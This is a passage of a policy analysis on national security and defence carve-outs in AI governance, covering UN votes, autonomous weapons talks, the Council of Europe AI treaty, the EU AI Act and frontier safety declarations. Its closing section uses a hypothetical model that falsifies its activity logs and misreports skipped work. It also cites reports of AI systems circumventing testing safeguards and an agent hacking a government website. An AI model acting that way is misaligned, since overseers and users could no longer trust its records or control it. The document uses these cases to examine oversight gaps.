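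### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The United States voted in favour, but a year later it voted against a similar text. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's concern that the resolution could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology".

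The resolution fell far short of that. It encouraged states to study the opportunities and risks of military AI and arranged a three-day meeting in Geneva. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the votes on this and two related resolutions from the same day. One of those two demanded human control over nuclear command systems that include AI, and the other concerned autonomous weapons.

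| Subject | Body and date | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents include | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | General Assembly, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | United States, Russia, Israel | United Nations |
| AI in nuclear command | General Assembly, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel | United Nations |
| Autonomous weapons | General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | United States, Russia, Israel | United Nations |

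The United States did not attend the Geneva meeting in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants discussed measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information, but reached no consensus. Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed" to any binding measure. The only point most participants agreed on was that they should hold more consultations.

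In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a third resolution on military AI with 171 votes in favour, five more than in the committee a year earlier. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the new text provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. The number of states in favour is very large and still rising, but the United States has moved from supporter to opponent, and China's support for further discussion doesn't commit it to any rule.

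Two UN General Assembly resolutions from 2024 apply only to the "non-military domain": a US-led one in March on safe and trustworthy AI, and a Chinese-led one in July on helping poorer countries develop AI. The Assembly adopted both without a vote. It put the same limit on an August 2025 resolution that provided for a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against (AP, 2026).

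Supporters of separate rules recommend handling civilian AI in one process and military AI in another. Both processes now exist, but the civilian one has a standing scientific panel, while the military one has so far had a single three-day meeting.

Excluding military AI also no longer guarantees agreement on civilian AI. In November 2026, another Assembly committee approved a draft on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union had objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

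### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 parties include the United States, China, Russia, India and Israel, so the talks include the states that REAIM lacks. Decisions require consensus, so any one of those states can block them. The parties adopted their last new protocol in 2003.

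Pressure for a treaty grew in October 2026. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee at the convention's review conference, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries wanted one by 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 states in the First Committee voted that same month to move to negotiations on an instrument. Only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

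The review conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over two years. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Thöni expects the work to separate weapons that humanitarian law already forbids from those that states may use subject to rules. The Stop Killer Robots coalition called the mandate "watered-down".

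The parties left open whether the result will be legally binding, and the majority did not get a clear promise of a treaty. Before the conference, Løvold reported that the United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol. Both have now accepted a two-year timetable.

The consensus to draw up a text is still the best evidence so far for separate defence rules. Two governments that had voted against negotiations three weeks earlier joined it, though either could have blocked it. If the text becomes a binding protocol in 2028, defence will have binding rules of a kind that civilian AI has only in Europe's treaty and a few national laws. After 14 years of specialist talks, it could instead become another set of voluntary guidelines, much like the REAIM documents.

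### Which uses the texts cover

The wording of these agreements matters as much as the number of signatures, because some uses of AI could remain uncovered even if every agreement succeeded.

| Use of AI | Civilian texts | Military texts | What remains outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons that select their own targets | UNESCO: humans should not cede life and death decisions "as a rule" | REAIM, the Political Declaration, the Geneva talks | Little, but no binding rule specific to AI exists yet |
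| Targeting support for commanders | The same UNESCO sentence, arguably | REAIM and the Political Declaration | Probably outside any Geneva instrument |
| Intelligence analysis | Mostly silent | The Political Declaration, for armed forces | Civilian intelligence agencies |
| Domestic surveillance | UNESCO's undefined sentence on mass surveillance | None | Most work by security services |
| Military use of frontier models | Silent, or limited to civilian or public systems | General rules on testing, and one mention of the risk in REAIM | Shared tests and incident reports for classified models |

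Weapons get the most attention. International humanitarian law already applies to them and to strikes that software recommends, but the newer agreements cover targeting support less well than weapons. Klare reports that US forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026. Before the review conference, Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, asked what an agreement on autonomous weapons would do about such algorithmic warfare. It would probably do little, because most definitions of an autonomous weapon require that it attack without further human intervention. Those definitions exclude a system if an officer approves each target, even after a very short look.

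REAIM covers that situation in principle, and *Pathways to Action* lists training and fatigue among the factors that should determine how closely people are involved. The US government declined to endorse that text weeks before or during its use of Maven in Iran. The two earlier REAIM texts, which it had endorsed, also call for human oversight, but neither provides a way to find out how long the officers looked.

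The gap is largest for intelligence work. Suppose a civilian intelligence agency uses a language model in peacetime to read intercepted messages and put people on a watch list. The OECD's principles do not mention intelligence agencies, and the Paris statement covers only civil uses. The Political Declaration applies to armed forces, REAIM to the military domain, and humanitarian law to armed conflict. Among the AI agreements, only UNESCO's sentence on mass surveillance might apply, and the agency could argue that its search is targeted. Human rights treaties still apply, but people on the list can invoke them only if they learn of it. If the agency later passes the list to an air force, the military texts apply to the strike but probably not to the analysis that produced the list.

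Domestic surveillance by security services is in a similar position. *Pathways to Action* does not mention surveillance, which is understandable for a text on warfare, but this means the argument for moving military questions to specialists does not justify this part of the carve-outs. No group of governments has opened a specialist forum for the domestic use of AI by security services, and few have suggested one.

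Another reason neither set of texts fully covers frontier models is that the summit declarations on frontier AI concentrate on models that companies release, while the military agreements mostly assume systems built for a defined task. *Pathways to Action* mentions artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, once in passing, as something that could outpace methods of checking. Its general rules on testing would cover a language model in a military headquarters, but they are hard to apply because endorsers are supposed to test a system for defined uses, which a general-purpose model lacks.

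### Convergence without signatures

Defenders of separate rules reply that signatures are a poor measure of what armies do. Military practice can become more alike because officers train together, buy from the same companies and copy methods that work. American, British and NATO standards already use very similar language, though no treaty required it.

The best support for this reply comes from policy on nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States voted in 2025 against the resolution demanding human control over AI in nuclear command. Yet in 2022 the three had jointly declared that they would keep humans in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed, though not in a treaty, that humans and not AI should control such decisions. Four of the five recognised nuclear powers have therefore endorsed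 human control in their own words, so the three votes against the resolution do not show that those governments reject it.

UNIDIR (2026) describes less visible work that could spread such practices. The institute ran regional consultations, with Kenya as host for Africa, and published a summary of national policies on buying military AI and responding to incidents. On the sidelines of the A Coruña summit, its staff met researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing, who hold unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution in Washington. With the UN human rights office, it also launched voluntary guidelines for companies, helped by Microsoft, Hitachi America and others. A company that adopts one testing procedure for all its military customers could improve reliability more than another declaration would. However, UNIDIR notes that taking part in the guidelines does not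 mean endorsing them.

Practice can also converge on lower standards. Brekelmans told Reuters that Russia and China were "moving very fast" and that this made it urgent for others both to develop AI and to use it responsibly. If every army copies the fastest one, all may end up with shorter reviews and less time for human judgment. A shared text at least records what governments considered acceptable before the pressure to move faster grew.

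Convergence is also easiest to see where governments publish their rules, and in practice those rules are about weapons. Allied intelligence agencies may well share methods for checking AI analysis, and some may be good. But the public cannot see these methods, rival agencies are unlikely to adopt them, and a new government could drop them without outsiders noticing.

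## Whether carve-outs pass from voluntary texts into binding law

A government can quietly abandon a voluntary practice, but it has to leave a treaty or repeal a statute in public. Gradualists expect carve-outs to shrink as voluntary norms become binding law, while critics expect governments to copy the carve-outs into that law. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the best available test of these predictions because it is the first binding international treaty on AI and its drafters took the OECD, UNESCO and Bletchley texts into account.

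### The security clause from draft to draft

The early drafts had no exclusion for national security. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* (January 2023) excluded only AI systems "used for purposes related to national defense". An intelligence service would have counted as a public authority like any other, and any interference with someone's rights by its AI would have had to be lawful and "necessary in a democratic society".

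In July the committee's chair, Thomas Schneider of Switzerland, went further by putting forward the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its article on scope had no exclusion for security or defence. The draft mentioned them only at the start of the chapter on principles, among the grounds for restrictions that a state's domestic law and international obligations already permitted. This was close to the restriction model that human rights organisations prefer, but an asterisk marked the passage as a proposal that the committee had not yet discussed.

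By December the committee had finished a second reading, and four competing options on national security had replaced the chair's wording. The committee's draft of 18 December 2023 sets them out side by side:

- Option A: a party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to AI that protects "essential" security interests, including through foreign intelligence, if it follows international law and respects democratic institutions.
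- Option A2: nearly the same, without the condition on democratic institutions.
- Option B: the treaty does not limit measures that a party "determines are necessary" to protect its security, consistent with its international obligations.
- Option C: a party "may restrict" the treaty's provisions if AI activities are necessary to protect essential security interests and follow international law.

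Option B resembles the self-judging clause in trade law, because the state itself decides what is necessary. Option C is a restriction, and Ævarsdóttir's later amendment for the Parliamentary Assembly used much the same words.

Governments settled on something close to Option A but loosened it in three places. They dropped the word "essential", so Article 3(2) of the final treaty covers all national security interests. They widened the exemption from AI used "to protect" those interests to activities "related to the protection" of them. They also replaced the condition that exempted security activities "if" they complied with international law with a clause that exempts them "with the understanding that" they comply. This makes it harder than under Option A for a lawyer to argue that a service that broke human rights law lost its exemption.

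| Text | National security | National defence |
|---|---|---|
| Revised zero draft, January 2023 | No exclusion | Outside the treaty |
| Consolidated draft, July 2023 | Only restrictions that existing law permits | Only restrictions that existing law permits |
| Draft after second reading, December 2023 | Four options, from self-judging to restriction | Outside the treaty |
| Final Article 3, 2024 | Parties need not apply the treaty | Outside the treaty |

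### What Article 3 leaves out

The final treaty deals with national security and national defence in separate paragraphs. A party is "not required" to apply the treaty to national security activities, but may choose to. The explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty interprets the treaty's reference to international law strictly. Security activities that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law and, where a state's human rights treaties demand it, be necessary and proportionate. The exemption applies "only if and insofar" as an activity relates to national security. The treaty still covers ordinary policing, even against threats to public security, unless national security is at stake. It also covers a dual-use system when somebody intends to use it for purposes other than national security.

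These limits are useful, but they are mostly in the explanatory report, which opens with a statement that it is not an authoritative interpretation, though a court could still consult it. The European Commission (2025) reads the clause similarly, writing that security activities "must be, in any case" consistent with human rights law.

The paragraph on defence has no such reference. It excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the treaty altogether. The drafters took this wording from the Council of Europe's 1949 statute. The explanatory report adds only that international law still covers military AI. Babická and Giacomin doubt that the statute required so broad an exclusion. They accept that the statute keeps the organisation out of weaponry, alliances and the conduct of military operations, but note that it also gives it authority over human rights.

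The treaty permits no reservations except one for federal states, so a government that wanted an exemption for its intelligence service had to get it into the text.

### Who wanted the exclusion

The negotiators worked mostly in private. In September 2022 the committee created a drafting group "composed of potential Parties" (Council of Europe, 2022), which excluded NGOs. According to a Euractiv report cited in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the United States had asked for their exclusion so that countries' positions would not become public.

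Vladislava Stoyanova (2025), a legal scholar at Lund University, asked the secretariat for the preparatory papers, which were not public. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, she instead compares the published drafts and finds that the concrete level of protection fell. The early drafts regulated companies directly and gave people specific rights, such as human review of a decision. The July 2023 draft dropped the direct regulation and most of those rights. She does not think the treaty's more abstract wording necessarily makes its obligations weaker. Unlike the other protections, the security clause was strictest in the July draft and was weakened later.

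*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) gives the fullest account of governments' positions. This study from the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a Berlin think tank, relies largely on interviews that it cites only by number. According to the study, the United States wanted the treaty to cover national security. American officials reasoned that a country such as China could not then join without accepting limits on its security services. They also thought that states that respect human rights should not exempt themselves on security grounds.

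The resistance came mainly from the EU. The European Commission negotiated for the EU's member states while they were arguing over the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the act excluded military AI but did not expressly mention national security. Member states insisted on excluding both, citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". After winning that argument, they gave the Commission no mandate to include national security in the convention. The Americans eventually accepted that the EU and other states would not change their position. Babická and Giacomin also report that the Commission lobbied for an explicit exclusion to match the AI Act.

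The United States may have risked little by taking this position. The Senate seemed unlikely to ratify the treaty, and China could join only by invitation, with the consent of every party. Still, the position counts against the argument that the largest military powers demand carve-outs. On this clause, the United States, which has the most powerful armed forces, asked for more coverage than European governments with strong human rights records did.

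It also aligned the US government with the NGOs it had helped to exclude. Civil society groups warned in September 2023 that security exemptions could help authoritarian governments, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). Hoxtell credits civil society with the reference to international law in the final clause. But all four December options already contained such a reference, so any gains the campaign made probably came before then.

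### Wider membership and slow ratification

Hoxtell concludes that the exemptions for companies and national security will probably weaken the treaty but made wider membership possible. There is good evidence that the exemption for companies helped widen membership. The United States insisted that it could accept binding rules only for public bodies and firms acting for them, and it signed after the other negotiators agreed to make wider coverage optional.

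The national security exclusion involved a different trade. It kept EU governments satisfied, and most of them were already committed to the treaty, which required little more of them than the AI Act did. It may also have made the treaty easier for states with abusive security services to join, which the American negotiators had wanted to prevent.

Membership has grown slowly. Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed in June 2026. Fifteen are Council of Europe members outside the EU, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others are the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026.

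In October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database still showed no other ratification, so the treaty was not in force. It needs five, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, and it does not plan for its 27 governments to join separately, so those three will probably have to come from countries such as Norway or Ukraine. The treaty currently lacks support even within the Council of Europe's usual circle, and GPPi (2026) argues that its success depends on support from beyond that circle.

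### What "exclusively" does in the EU AI Act

The AI Act binds all 27 EU members, but Article 2(3) exempts AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on purpose, regardless of the technology or the customer. If a company sells one product to both an army and a police force, the act covers the product but not the army's use of it.

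The convention has no such word. During the talks, Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*, a summary of a Euractiv report, described the treaty's carve-outs as "much broader in scope than those in the AI Act". That description fits the final wording on national security but not on law enforcement, which the treaty covers.

Suppose a company builds software that matches faces in drone footage against a watch list, and sells it only to an army for guarding bases abroad.

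1. The sale is exclusively for military purposes, so the company owes nothing under the act. It does not have to document its training data or test the software's accuracy to the act's standards.
2. The police in a large city borrow the software to look for a murder suspect at a street festival. This is law enforcement, and under Recital 24 even a temporary use of that kind brings the system inside the act. The police must make sure that it complies, because they are the ones using it for a new purpose.
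3. If they search faces live, Article 5 forbids it except for a few purposes. Finding a murder suspect is one of them, but national law must allow the search and a court or independent authority must normally approve it in advance. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights.
4. If they search recorded footage later, the ban does not apply. The software is then a high-risk system, for which the act requires documentation, accuracy testing and human oversight, though most of those duties have not yet taken effect. The police would need records that the company never had to create, so they might have to give up the software or pay for a compliant version.
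5. Now suppose the authorities fear a terrorist attack on the festival. Preventing one is a purpose for which the police may search faces under Article 5, and it is also a classic task of an intelligence service. Whether the act applies therefore depends largely on which of the two runs the search.

The reverse case leaves more protection in place. If the company had designed the software for police and an army took a copy, the act would not cover the army's use, but the soldiers would still have tested and documented software.

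### How the EU's position on the convention relies on the act

The EU carries out the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. The act excludes national security, so the EU has no AI law that applies the convention to intelligence services, even though the convention would allow it to do so.

The convention's parties will meet regularly to discuss its operation, and can recommend interpretations and consider amendments. Recital 4 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025), prepared the year before ratification, cites the exclusions in the treaty and the act, along with Article 4(2), and concludes that the Commission should "refrain from discussing or taking any position" on national security AI at those meetings.

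This is a setback for those who hoped to strengthen the treaty gradually. Kleijssen, the former Council of Europe director, had expected the parties to do that through these meetings. The EU wants 27 votes there, one for each of its members, but its representative is supposed to stay silent on the subject. National governments control their security services, but under the EU's plan they would not be parties, though they could send officials to accompany the Commission. The instruction to stay silent is in a recital, which has less force than an operative article, and a future Council could reverse it. For now, though, the only party that has ratified the treaty has ruled out the discussion needed to narrow the exclusion.

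### Whether the voluntary texts caused the exclusions

The critics correctly predicted that binding law would have carve-outs, since both the treaty and the AI Act exclude national security and defence, but their account of the cause is much weaker. The OECD and UNESCO texts contained no scope exclusion for defence to copy. The Paris statement did, but it came out in February 2025, after governments had completed both laws.

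Older law better explains the AI Act's national security exclusion. The Council of Europe's statute has excluded defence since 1949, and the EU's 1995 data protection directive did not apply to defence or state security. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to member states, took its present form in 2009. The current data protection regulation also excludes national security. The Act's drafters had decades of precedents and hardly needed the OECD's silence as a model.

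The AI Act's exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved, and the same phrase appears in the convention's explanatory report, which shows borrowing between the two binding texts. The wording looks like an attempt to avoid a ruling on AI similar to one from 2020, when the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law applied when governments ordered telecoms companies to keep or hand over data for national security, because the companies were doing the work. The treaty did take the OECD's definition of an AI system from the voluntary texts, so soft law can shape binding law when drafters find it useful.

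Constitutional rules only partly explain the AI treaty's national security carve-out. The 1949 statute does not mention national security. Article 4(2) applies only to the EU, and although it leaves national security to member states, it does not forbid them to accept limits. Many of the same governments had agreed in 2018 to apply the Council of Europe's updated data protection convention to national security. They could have negotiated that part of the AI treaty themselves.

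South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also exempts AI used solely for national defence or security, although South Korea has no equivalent of Article 4(2). This suggests that governments tend to exclude security from AI law whether or not their constitutions require it, and that Article 4(2) gave European governments a convenient reason to do so.

### Laws and rulings that bring security uses under review

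Courts have continued to review security agencies under older law. In May 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Poland's secret surveillance regime, including powers under an anti-terrorism act. The applicants could not prove they had been watched, but the court accepted their case because the system's secrecy made proof impossible. In October 2024 Germany's Constitutional Court found parts of the foreign intelligence service's power to search international communications for cyber threats unconstitutional, partly because independent oversight was inadequate. The court gave parliament until the end of 2026 to correct the law.

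Neither case was about AI, but intelligence services increasingly use AI for this kind of searching, and the same tests would apply to it. Two earlier rulings dealt with AI directly. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities screening air passengers for terrorism and serious crime could not use self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human involvement. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Moscow police had violated a peaceful protester's rights by using face recognition to identify and arrest him. Russia had already left the Council of Europe, so the ruling had little practical effect there.

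These rulings support the defenders' claim that security agencies excluded from AI law are still bound by other law. But the judges relied on human rights, data protection and constitutional law, none of which developed from the AI ethics texts, so the rulings do not support the gradualists.

The best example of a carve-out that became smaller is the European Media Freedom Act, an EU law that has limited the use of spyware against journalists since August 2025. France and other governments wanted an express national security exception in the article on spyware, and the Council included one in its negotiating position. The European Parliament opposed the exception, and the final text does not contain it. Using spyware requires a serious reason and approval, normally in advance, by a judge or another independent authority. The text states only that it respects member states' responsibilities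 under the EU treaties, which still lets a government invoke Article 4(2) in court. Negotiators reached this deal in December 2023, one week after agreeing on the AI Act. Article 4(2) was the same in both negotiations, so it cannot by itself explain why the AI Act has a broad exclusion and the media law does not.

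## Whether carve-outs weaken commitments on frontier AI safety

The AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention exempt certain uses of AI, such as searches by an intelligence service. Commitments on frontier AI safety mostly fall on the companies that build the models, and they apply before anyone has decided how a model will be used. A carve-out for security uses might therefore do less damage to these commitments than to a human rights treaty. But it might also do more damage, because a hospital and an army can run the same model. If the army finds a dangerous flaw and keeps it secret, the hospital will go on using the model.

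### The Bletchley and Seoul texts

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 does not mention armed forces or intelligence services. Its list of areas where people already use AI includes housing, employment, health and justice, but not defence. The signatories gave developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which includes testing. The declaration does not limit this responsibility to civilian developers, so on a plain reading it would also apply to a defence laboratory that built a frontier model. This made little practical difference in 2023, because companies built all the leading models.

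On the second day of the Bletchley summit, leading companies and a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed to cooperate on testing new models for risks to national security, safety and society. The governments were worried about what terrorists or hostile states might do with a model. In the published outcome, no government offered to let others test its own military models.

In Seoul in May 2024, ministers recognised a growing role for governments in promoting outside evaluations, but only of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models. The phrase arguably leaves out a model that a company builds for a single intelligence service. It also leaves out unreleased models that companies use internally.

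The companies themselves promised more in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen of them signed in Seoul. They agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during training where appropriate, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. These commitments have no exception for military customers. Companies may withhold details from the public if publication would increase risk, but they should share more with trusted bodies, including their home governments.

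The next two summits, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi a year later, added little on frontier safety.

### The September 2026 call

World leaders returned to the subject in September 2026 with the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. They wrote that AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards" and accessing real-world systems without permission. Around the same time, OpenAI revealed that one of its agents had hacked into an Australian government website during testing, according to Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026).

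The call has no security exclusion and does not mention military use. Its signatories want AI to stay under human control and everyone to develop and use it in line with international law. Since international law includes humanitarian law, it would be hard to argue that the call covers only civilian AI.

The leaders' requests could also apply to military models. They want companies to submit models to mandatory testing before deployment and governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could "enable verification" and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. These thresholds depend on what a model can do, so a classified model could cross them as easily as a commercial one. But the leaders only "call for" these steps, and a government can endorse a request to explore an institution without agreeing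 to let inspectors into its defence laboratories.

The list the President of Finland published includes leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. Companies in the United States and China build most frontier models, so the signatories were mainly asking for tests they could not order where the models are built.

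At the end of September, after a meeting at the White House, leading AI companies signed an accord to police themselves, which Euronews described as "morally binding". An accord among companies does not oblige any government to open its own systems to testing.

### What the November declaration covers

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security on 9 November 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that about 50 people took part, including US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration.

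The published versions differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups. A day later the Dutch government listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. Its list omits the civil society groups and one company, the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The Canadian version also lacks the word "verification", which appears among the urgent priorities in the Dutch version and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The public record does not explain either difference. The declaration is open to new endorsements, but a list more recent than the Dutch one is hard to find.

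Like the September call, the declaration does not mention defence, but several of its commitments depend on decisions that governments could make on security grounds.

Signatories agree to publish "the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations" in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They do not define "sensitive" or say who decides what qualifies. Some findings should stay private, such as a prompt that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. But a government could also classify as sensitive a finding that a model in military use deceives its operators, since an enemy might exploit the flaw.

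They also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. Each state chooses its own authorities, so the wording would allow Britain to make its AI Security Institute responsible for commercial models and the Ministry of Defence responsible for military ones. This is a kind of deferral clause, but a fairly demanding one, because it also requires evaluation by a "credible, competent and independent" third party. A defence ministry's private tests of its own models would be hard to describe as independent.

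The shutdown commitment does the most to close the gap that Seoul left. Developers promise mechanisms to stop model operations "within their control, including during training and internal use". A company therefore needs a way to stop an unreleased model, whether the model is meant for the public or an army. However, a company usually cannot control a copy that runs on a customer's own machines.

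The wording on incidents is looser. Signatories commit in general terms to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". For serious cyber and AI control incidents, they only "recognize the value" of stronger reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. Military incidents are not exempt, but governments are not required to report them.

Governments also promise secure channels for whistleblowers, including employees and "other relevant stakeholders". An officer who found a dangerous flaw in a classified model might qualify. But the declaration does not mention secrecy laws, so the officer could still face prosecution in many countries.

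CeSIA, a Paris non-profit that works on preventing major AI risks, complained that the declaration is too weak. Stanciuc also points out that it sets no shared risk limits, so each company or national authority decides how much risk is acceptable. In September 2025 CeSIA (2025) had announced a campaign for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI, such as mass surveillance and giving AI authority over nuclear launches. An agreement on those limits would apply directly to armies and security services. But the missing limits weaken the Paris declaration for civilian models too, so carve-outs are not the only reason it is weak.

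### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November, six days after the Paris meeting, the United States and nine other governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the chips, minerals and other supplies that AI needs. The other signatories are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain.

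The purpose of the San Francisco Declaration is national security, a subject the safety texts leave out. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories agreed that economic security is fundamental to national security and promised to protect sensitive technologies, including software and knowledge that could give hostile actors significant military or intelligence advantages. They also proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience. That group could take up dangerous models, but the reported terms do not mention safety testing or loss of human control.

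| | September call | Paris declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | 21 September | 9 November | 15 November |
| Governments | 20 countries and the European Commission on the first list | 9 | 10 |
| Companies | None | 9 | None |
| United States | Did not sign | Took part but did not sign | Signed as organiser |
| China | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |
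| Main aim | Keeping frontier models under control | Testing, shutdown and incident reporting | Protecting AI technology and supplies |
| National security | No mention of military use | No mention of military use | Central to the text |

Only Britain and Japan appear on both the Paris and San Francisco lists. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the September call and the San Francisco text. No government appears on all three published lists, but the signatories do not form rival camps. In June 2026, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway as members of Pax Silica, and all four later signed the September call.

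The San Francisco text is probably no easier to enforce than the Paris one. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found that the San Francisco text does not settle how governments will carry out their commitments. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* notes earlier criticism of the initiative as non-binding and unfocused, but still considers it useful. The US government's absence from Paris does not show that it objects to every voluntary AI agreement, because it signed one that serves its own security policy.

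The two agreements may conflict for Britain and Japan. Suppose evaluators discover a way to make a model find flaws in widely used software. The Paris signatories should publish this evaluation finding if it is not sensitive. But it could also give a hostile intelligence service an advantage, and the San Francisco signatories should protect such knowledge. Officials could therefore use the San Francisco definition to decide what counts as "sensitive" in the Paris declaration. Withholding the method would often be sensible, but officials could apply the same reasoning to a flaw that other countries need to know about.

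The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), accused the ten governments of building "an exclusive small circle" and argued that a few countries cannot define AI governance. The San Francisco text does not name China, but its references to economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers make it fairly clear that China is the target. The accusation is harder to apply to the September call, which is open to leaders of every country.

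### One model in five stages

Companies already supply versions of the same frontier model to civilian and security customers. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies. These models refuse less often when handling classified material. The French armed forces have an agreement with Mistral AI, which also sells to ordinary businesses. Both companies signed the Paris declaration.

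Suppose a company and its home government have both signed a voluntary AI ethics agreement. The company trains a new model that sometimes falsifies its own activity logs after failing at part of a task. It plans to sell the model to the public, an army and an intelligence service.

| Stage | Paris commitments that still apply | Who would probably learn of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Shutdown mechanism; monitoring and protected reporting lines | The company |
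| Testing | Independent evaluation where appropriate; publication of non-sensitive findings | The company, its evaluators and perhaps the public |
| Internal use | Shutdown mechanism; monitoring and protected reporting lines | The company |
| Classified deployment | Disclosure of known risks; standards under a national authority | The intelligence service, and the company if the service tells it |
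| Incident reporting | A general commitment to share information | Perhaps nobody outside the service |

During training, it makes no difference who the future customer is. The company has promised to have a way to stop the training run, and it has recognised the importance of monitoring new capabilities and protecting researchers who report problems. This would change if the army trained the model itself. The declaration's shutdown commitment applies to "developers of frontier models", but only companies have signed as developers, and the army could argue that its government signed as a policy maker rather than as a developer.

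Next, independent evaluators test the model and reproduce the problem in long tasks. They can publish the general result and withhold the prompts that trigger the problem. The army then orders a version that refuses fewer requests. The safety standards are supposed to apply throughout a model's life, so the new version should meet them too. The national authority decides whether that version needs new tests.

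For several months, the company's engineers use the model to write code and run experiments. The shutdown commitment explicitly covers internal use, so the engineers need to be able to stop the model if it starts tampering with records. The Seoul ministers' statement on outside evaluation would not cover the model at this point, because nobody outside the company can obtain it.

The intelligence service then installs a copy of the model on a closed network, where the company can no longer monitor it or shut it down. The company's shutdown commitment therefore has little practical effect, and the service never made one itself. The service could instead rent the model on the company's own servers, which would leave the company with more control, but a service with highly secret data may refuse. The company should still warn the service about the falsified logs, since it has promised to disclose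 known risks.

Some weeks later, analysts at the service discover that the model skipped part of a set of intercepted messages and recorded that it had read them all, which is a worse flaw than the tests suggested. The company might be able to correct the flaw if the analysts report it, but a report could reveal which messages they had intercepted. If they stay silent, a hospital that uses the public version will not learn that its logs may also be false.

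In this example, the carve-outs do little harm to safety before the company delivers the model. They do much more harm afterwards, because the company loses control of the model and the service has no firm duty to report. This is true even though the Paris declaration contains no security exclusion.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

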